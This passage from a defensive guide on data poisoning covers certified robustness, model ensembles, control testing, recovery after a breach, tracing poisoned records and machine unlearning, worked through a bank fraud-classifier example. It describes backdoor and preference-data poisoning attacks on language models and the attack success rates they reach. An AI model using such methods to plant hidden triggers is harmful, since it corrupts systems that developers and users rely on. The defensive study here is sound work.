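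*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to certify a single, ordinary training run, which suits a team that can't split its data. After each training step, the program calculates a range for every parameter that covers every value an attacker could have caused with a limited number of poisoned records. At the end, it looks for the worst behaviour possible within those ranges, including a successful backdoor. If the attacker can insert arbitrary records, the training must also clip each record's gradient. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges can be much wider than necessary. Their method measures how vulnerable a model is but does not make it more robust.

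### Voting with language models

Splitting the data is difficult for language models, which need a great deal of text and are expensive to run. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies the method only to preference data, the human judgements of answers used late in training. The researchers divided this data among 20 copies of OLMo-1B, a small open model, and chose each word or part of a word by majority vote. They then manipulated 10% of the data to make the model bring up a chosen subject, such as Starbucks. The attack succeeded in 0% to 3% of tests on the voting models, compared with 9% to 47% on a single model, depending on the subject and on how much randomness the model's answers contained.

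No certificate could have guaranteed this, because the poison almost certainly reached all 20 models and a 20-model vote has a radius of at most ten. The researchers call their certificates conservative and expect such ensembles to do much better against practical attacks than in the worst case. One possible reason is that each model received only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, and Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Another is that models which have only partly learned the habit rarely insert the chosen subject at the same point in an answer, so the vote removes it.

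If the first explanation is right, splitting the data can force an attacker to plant more poisoned documents, even where it guarantees nothing. Suppose a backdoor needs 250 poisoned documents per model. An attacker who can't predict the split has to plant about 5,000 to corrupt most of 20 models, and one who knows the hash needs 11 × 250 = 2,750. But the developer has to run all 20 models to generate each word, and each model has learned from only a twentieth of the data being split.

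### Ignoring the model that disagrees

OWASP recommends a looser version of this defence in its guide to development-time threats. A team splits the training set at random, trains a model on each part and ignores any model whose output deviates from the others, which may be a sign of poisoning. OWASP does not specify how many models to train, how far a model must deviate to be ignored, or what to do if several models deviate, so a team following the advice can't calculate how many poisoned records the defence can tolerate.

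Excluding models that deviate could even help the fraud attacker. If 98 of the bank's 100 models were trained on planted records, the two clean models may be the ones that deviate. Even before an attack, the 15 or so models that were trained on this merchant's genuine frauds may disagree with the other 85 because their training data is more relevant, and excluding them would remove the bank's best evidence.

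Disagreement among the models is more useful as a reason to investigate. The bank can send payments with close votes to a person and list the merchants on which the models disagree most. If one model votes differently from the rest on many payments, an investigator can examine only its 8,000 training records instead of all 800,000, and the bank can retrain that model without retraining the other 99.

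## Testing the controls and recovering from a poisoned stage

A permission list shows the access the bank intended to grant, but actual access changes over time, for example when someone grants a temporary exception for an urgent repair and nobody withdraws it. The bank should therefore regularly attempt actions its controls forbid and keep the logs as evidence.

Official documents give little guidance on testing these controls. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 21* requires government agencies to secure the infrastructure they use for training, validation and testing, but refers them to general security manuals for details. Sotiropoulos suggests using his guide to the UK Code to write a test plan, but leaves it to standards bodies and auditors to decide how to verify each provision.

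### Tests to run

| Test | Result if the control works | Poison it would not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| From every role, attempt each write the role should not have | The store refuses, and the log shows the attempt | Poison that enters through permitted writes |
| Change one label in a copy of a snapshot and start training | The job stops before it loads any data | Records that were false when the bank signed them |
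| Search for records shared between sets | The only matches are duplicates the tester planted | Poison that arrived before the split |
| Repeat a run from its logged seed | The records come in the same order | Poison in the records themselves |
| Insert marked records at each stage of a test copy | The tester can see where each record stopped | Poison unlike the marked records |

Tests for forbidden writes are easy to automate. The bank has eleven roles and twelve stores, which makes 132 combinations, and a script can try them all after every change of permissions. It should use each role's real credentials and write a small new file, so that a write that succeeds does no damage. It should also make the writes that each role is allowed. Otherwise, an expired password could make every write fail, and the controls would appear to work perfectly. The test for administrators is whether one of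 them can change a permission alone.

A training job that rejects a changed label may still accept other substitutions. The tester should also give it an old snapshot whose signature is still valid, and swap a file after the job checks it but before the job reads it for training.

The search for shared records should compare the contents of payments as well as their identifiers, because a copy may have a new identifier. Before searching, the tester adds 20 duplicates to a copy of the validation set, some with the amount changed by a few cents. If the search finds only 12 of them, then finding no shared records in the real sets is weak evidence that there are none.

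The bank tests its data checks with marked records, which are harmless false payments whose identifiers the tester keeps on a private list. A visible mark, such as a special customer name, would make them too easy to catch. The bank inserts the records into a copy of the pipeline at the source, during collection, after preparation and through customer feedback. The copy has its own keys, so nothing in it can reach the real data stores. Some records should be crude, with impossible dates or missing fields, and others should imitate the fraud attack.

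The bank needs to insert enough marked records to estimate the leak rate reliably. If the checks stop all of 20 marked records, the true leak rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the attacker could get the necessary 21 planted records into training with about 150 attempts. If the checks stop all of 300, the leak rate is at most about 1% at the same confidence, and the attacker would need at least about 2,100 attempts.

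The bank can then train a classifier on the test copy, which contains the 500 planted payments, and check whether its merchant-by-merchant comparison reveals the backdoor.

### What a questionnaire can establish

Customers usually can't run these tests on a supplier, so many send a questionnaire instead. UMass, for example, requires every supplier of AI or machine-learning products to complete the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT). EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, publishes the questionnaire and added questions about AI in 2025.

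One of these, AIML-01, concerns whether the supplier keeps its AI's learning data separate from live customer data, as paraphrased in *ML Data Environment Separation* from HECVAT Pro, a commercial service that explains the questions. A supplier could truthfully answer "yes" if it had separated only the records, but not the permissions or the data flows.

A "yes" probably raises the supplier's score before anyone looks at evidence. Under EDUCAUSE's instructions, *How to Use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*, an answer counts in the supplier's favour if it matches the "compliant response" chosen by the volunteers who wrote the question. Critical questions count most, and HECVAT Pro lists AIML-01 as critical. The reviewer can override the result or ask for more information, and according to SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0* (2025), suppliers have to expand on a "yes" as well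 as a "no". But permissions can change many times a year, and according to EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT 4* (2025), a supplier needs to complete the questionnaire only once a year and can send the same answers to every institution.

HECVAT Pro warns that some teams separate the data but not the access rights, and that others forget that backups, logs and analytics systems can mix training and production data. A better question for customers would therefore be which accounts can write to both stores, including their backups. For each of its questions, Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) shows suppliers one answer that is too vague and one that is specific enough to evaluate. For AIML-01, "we follow best practice on data separation" would be too vague, while "no account can write to both stores, and we attach last month's log of refused attempts" would give the customer something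 to check.

Certification is stronger evidence because an outside assessor examines the supplier, but the assessment can still consist largely of reading documents. HITRUST, a US certification body, offers an AI security certificate with up to 44 requirements, valid for one or two years. One requires the organisation to evaluate at least every six months whether its training data needs additional measures against poisoning, and to implement those it considers necessary. HITRUST's example tests for assessors include inspecting the documents from this evaluation. An organisation that concluded in writing that it needed no additional measures would apparently pass. Other requirements are more practical, such as linking each model to its data set and pipeline settings. The bank could not carry out the recovery described below without that link.

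### Recovering from a breach found after six weeks

Suppose the bank now releases a snapshot every week, trains a model on it and gives the model its usual two-week limited release. On day 0, just after snapshot 40, an attacker steals the preparation job's key. From the second week, the attacker adds 100 false payments a week to the draft data before the split. The merchant is busy, so the approver does not notice them. The bank does not yet compare its models merchant by merchant, so the poisoned models pass their tests. On day 43, a review of the access logs reveals the theft.

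| Day | Snapshot | Planted records so far | Its model on day 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | Retired |
| 7 | 41 | 0 | Retired |
| 14 | 42 | 100 | Retired after a week in full use |
| 21 | 43 | 200 | Retired after a week in full use |
| 28 | 44 | 300 | In full use |
| 35 | 45 | 400 | In limited release |
| 42 | 46 | 500 | In limited release |

The bank first revokes the key and stops all retraining and releases. It also extends the write-once locks on its snapshots and logs, because some could expire during the investigation. New payments can keep collecting in quarantine, and analysts can write rules against new kinds of fraud.

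Next the bank looks for the earliest affected snapshot. Someone with the stolen key could read the quarantined payments and signed labels but not change them. If the bank still has them, it can rerun the approved preparation script on them in a fresh environment and compare the output with each snapshot. Snapshot 41 matches, but snapshot 42 contains 100 payments that never passed through quarantine. The access log shows only the first use that someone noticed, so the bank should also check every snapshot made since it last changed the key. If that was ten weeks before the discovery, it has to check snapshots 37 to 40 as well. This method would not work against a dishonest supplier or staged payments, because those records did pass through quarantine. The bank would then have to suspect every snapshot that contains anything from that supplier or those accounts.

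The bank then lists every model trained on snapshots 42 to 46. Five are in the table, but there may also be unreleased candidates, copies in other departments, and models trained on a poisoned model's predictions. The bank should be able to find them through the manifests and run logs. The poisoned models have also affected production data, because they have been approving payments since the first limited release on day 14. The oldest of these payments is 29 days old, so the 60-day quarantine has kept all of them out of training. The bank should rescore them with a clean model and send any that the clean model would have blocked to an investigator.

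The bank also has to find out whether the same key could write to the validation data. Here it could, because the preparation job supplies both the training and validation sets, and about 50 of the 500 planted payments are in the validation set. The scores used to approve models 42 to 46 are therefore unreliable, and so are the models' blocking thresholds. The bank has to test the models on a trusted set that reached it by another route. If it has none, it must build one before it can call any model clean.

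The bank can return to model 41 once that model has passed a test on the trusted set, including this merchant's known frauds. By replacing model 44 with model 41, the bank loses three weeks of new examples. If fraud losses are mounting, it can switch on the first day to model 36, which predates the key, and change to model 41 later. AWS recommends keeping versions of both data and models so that a team can go back quickly. The bank should also rehearse the switch, since an old model may not run if the format of the payment data has changed.

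It retrains on the output of the repeated preparation, snapshot 46 without the planted records. It should start from fresh parameters, because continuing from model 46 could carry the backdoor over.

Retraining works only if the bank has removed nearly all the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, warn that when a team identifies only some of the poisoned records, the rest can put the trigger back into the retrained model. If the bank found 450 of the 500 planted payments, the remaining 50 would still reduce the merchant's fraud proportion to 29%. To keep it above half, the bank has to find at least 481, or 96%.

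Finally, the bank compares the new model with models 41 and 46 on the trusted set. Model 46 scores the merchant's 20 known frauds at about 4%, and the new model should score them about as high as model 41 does. The bank should keep model 46 in a locked store so that it can use the known backdoor to check whether future tests can detect one.

### Tracing a bad prediction back to its records

Suppose instead that accomplices planted the records by making real payments, and the bank knows only that its model lets certain stolen cards through. It has to work backwards from the predictions to the records responsible. The direct way is to remove one record z, retrain, and see how much less the model favours the bad answer:

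influence(z) = ℓ(bad answer, trained without z) − ℓ(bad answer, trained with z)

Here ℓ is the loss when the bad answer counts as correct, so a large positive value means z helped to produce that answer. Calculating this exactly for 800,000 payments would take 800,000 training runs, so researchers estimate the influence instead. One common method compares gradients to find records that moved the parameters in a direction that made the bad answer more likely. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes a method by Shan and colleagues that groups records by estimated influence, removes the groups with no connection to the bad answer, and repeats the process on the rest.

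How accurately a bad answer can be traced to poisoned training examples depends heavily on the method. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports an experiment with 5,000 training examples for language models, 5% of them poisoned so that a short prefix changed the sentiment of the answer. Starting from a single bad answer, a method based on the models' internal representations of the text found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Gradient-based methods consistently did badly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

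The results also depend on what the investigator asks. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) describes tests in which poisoned and harmless training examples contain the same trigger, and a good method should flag only the poisoned ones. The bank has the same problem with its merchant code. If it asks which records lowered the score of a fraudulent payment at this merchant, honest payments there will also rank high, because they too trained the model to give the merchant's payments lower scores. Subtracting each record's influence on an ordinary payment at the same merchant should remove many of these honest payments from the list.

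An attacker can make tracing harder by making poison resemble clean data, spreading the effect over many records so that each has little influence, or using records that do harm only in combination. Tracing also can't begin until someone notices a bad prediction.

It is therefore better for finding the source of an attack than for listing every planted record. If the ten highest-ranked payments all come from accounts opened in the same week, the bank can investigate those accounts and remove all their records, including those that ranked low. That gives the bank a better chance of reaching the 96% it needs.

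### Retraining only the affected parts

Retraining a small fraud classifier from scratch is cheap, but retraining a large model may take weeks. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a cheaper procedure called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. They designed it for people who withdraw permission to use their data. A team using it

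1. divides the training records at random into S shards and trains a separate model on each, much like the partitions in the previous section;
2. divides each shard into R slices, trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, saving the parameters before adding each slice;
3. combines the models' predictions, for example by a vote;
4. removes a record by going back to the parameters saved before its slice and retraining only that shard's model from there.

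The result is a set of models that the team could have obtained if the record had never existed. Bourtoule and colleagues exclude poisoning from their setting because this guarantee is stricter than a defence against poisoning needs. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) adds that the guarantee covers only removals chosen without looking at the models. A bank that traces poison from bad predictions does look at them, so the guarantee doesn't cover its removals. This limit probably matters more for privacy than for removing poison, because the models are still retrained without the removed records.

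With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues removed eight records from a shopping dataset 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 records from a dataset of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder dataset with 1,000 classes, removing 39 records was only 1.36 times as fast. Top-five accuracy, the share of images whose correct class was among the model's five best guesses, fell by 19.45 points because each model had too few examples of each class. Starting from a model already trained on public data reduced the loss. In a test with ten shards on CIFAR-100, top-five accuracy fell by less than one point.

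The saving shrinks quickly as the number of records to remove, K, rises. If they fall at random, the expected number of records the team has to train on again, ignoring slices, is

N · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

N is the size of the training set, and (1 − 1/S)^K is the chance that a shard contains none of the K records. The table applies this to the bank's 800,000 training records.

| Records to remove | Share retrained, 20 shards | Share retrained, 100 shards |
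|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 21 | 66% | 19% |
| 60 | 95% | 45% |
| 400 | 100% | 98% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that the benefit disappears once the number of removals exceeds about three times the number of shards, or about 60 removals for 20 shards. The fraud attack put about 400 records into the training set, far more than 60, so random shards would give the bank almost no benefit.

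The bank can retrain fewer models if it chooses which records each model learns from. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping records that people are likely to ask to have deleted. To defend against poisoning, the bank would instead group records that one attacker could have written. If it already splits its records among 100 models by merchant code, as in the previous section, it has to retrain only one model, on about 8,000 records. It could also group records by supplier, but then each model would learn from only one supplier's customers.

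Slices can help even when the poison has reached every shard. Suppose each shard holds a year of payments in 52 equal weekly slices, and the poison is only in the last five. The bank can return to the parameters saved before those weeks and repeat only the last five steps. These take more than five fifty-seconds of the work, because each step also trains on all the earlier slices:

(48 + 49 + 50 + 51 + 52) / (1 + 2 + … + 52) = 250 / 1,378 ≈ 18%

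This requires write-once storage for the saved parameters, or the attacker could alter them. Slices also don't help with decision trees, which the team has to rebuild from the beginning when data is added. Bourtoule and colleagues filled their slices at random, so their finding that slicing does not reduce accuracy may not hold for weekly slices.

Other methods try to remove the effect of poisoned records by adjusting the finished model without retraining it. *MUBox* (2025) tested several on image classifiers, assuming the owner already knew which records were poisoned, and found that success varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack. One method stopped preserving accuracy when the number of flipped labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Schoepf and Foster's method, designed for an owner who has found only part of the poison, reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.41%, compared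 with 5.68% for an earlier method. An attacker may also be able to slow the removal with specially crafted poisoned records, as *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes. These methods are of little use to a bank with a clean model from before the breach. They are more relevant to a developer whose only model is poisoned and who cannot afford to train another.
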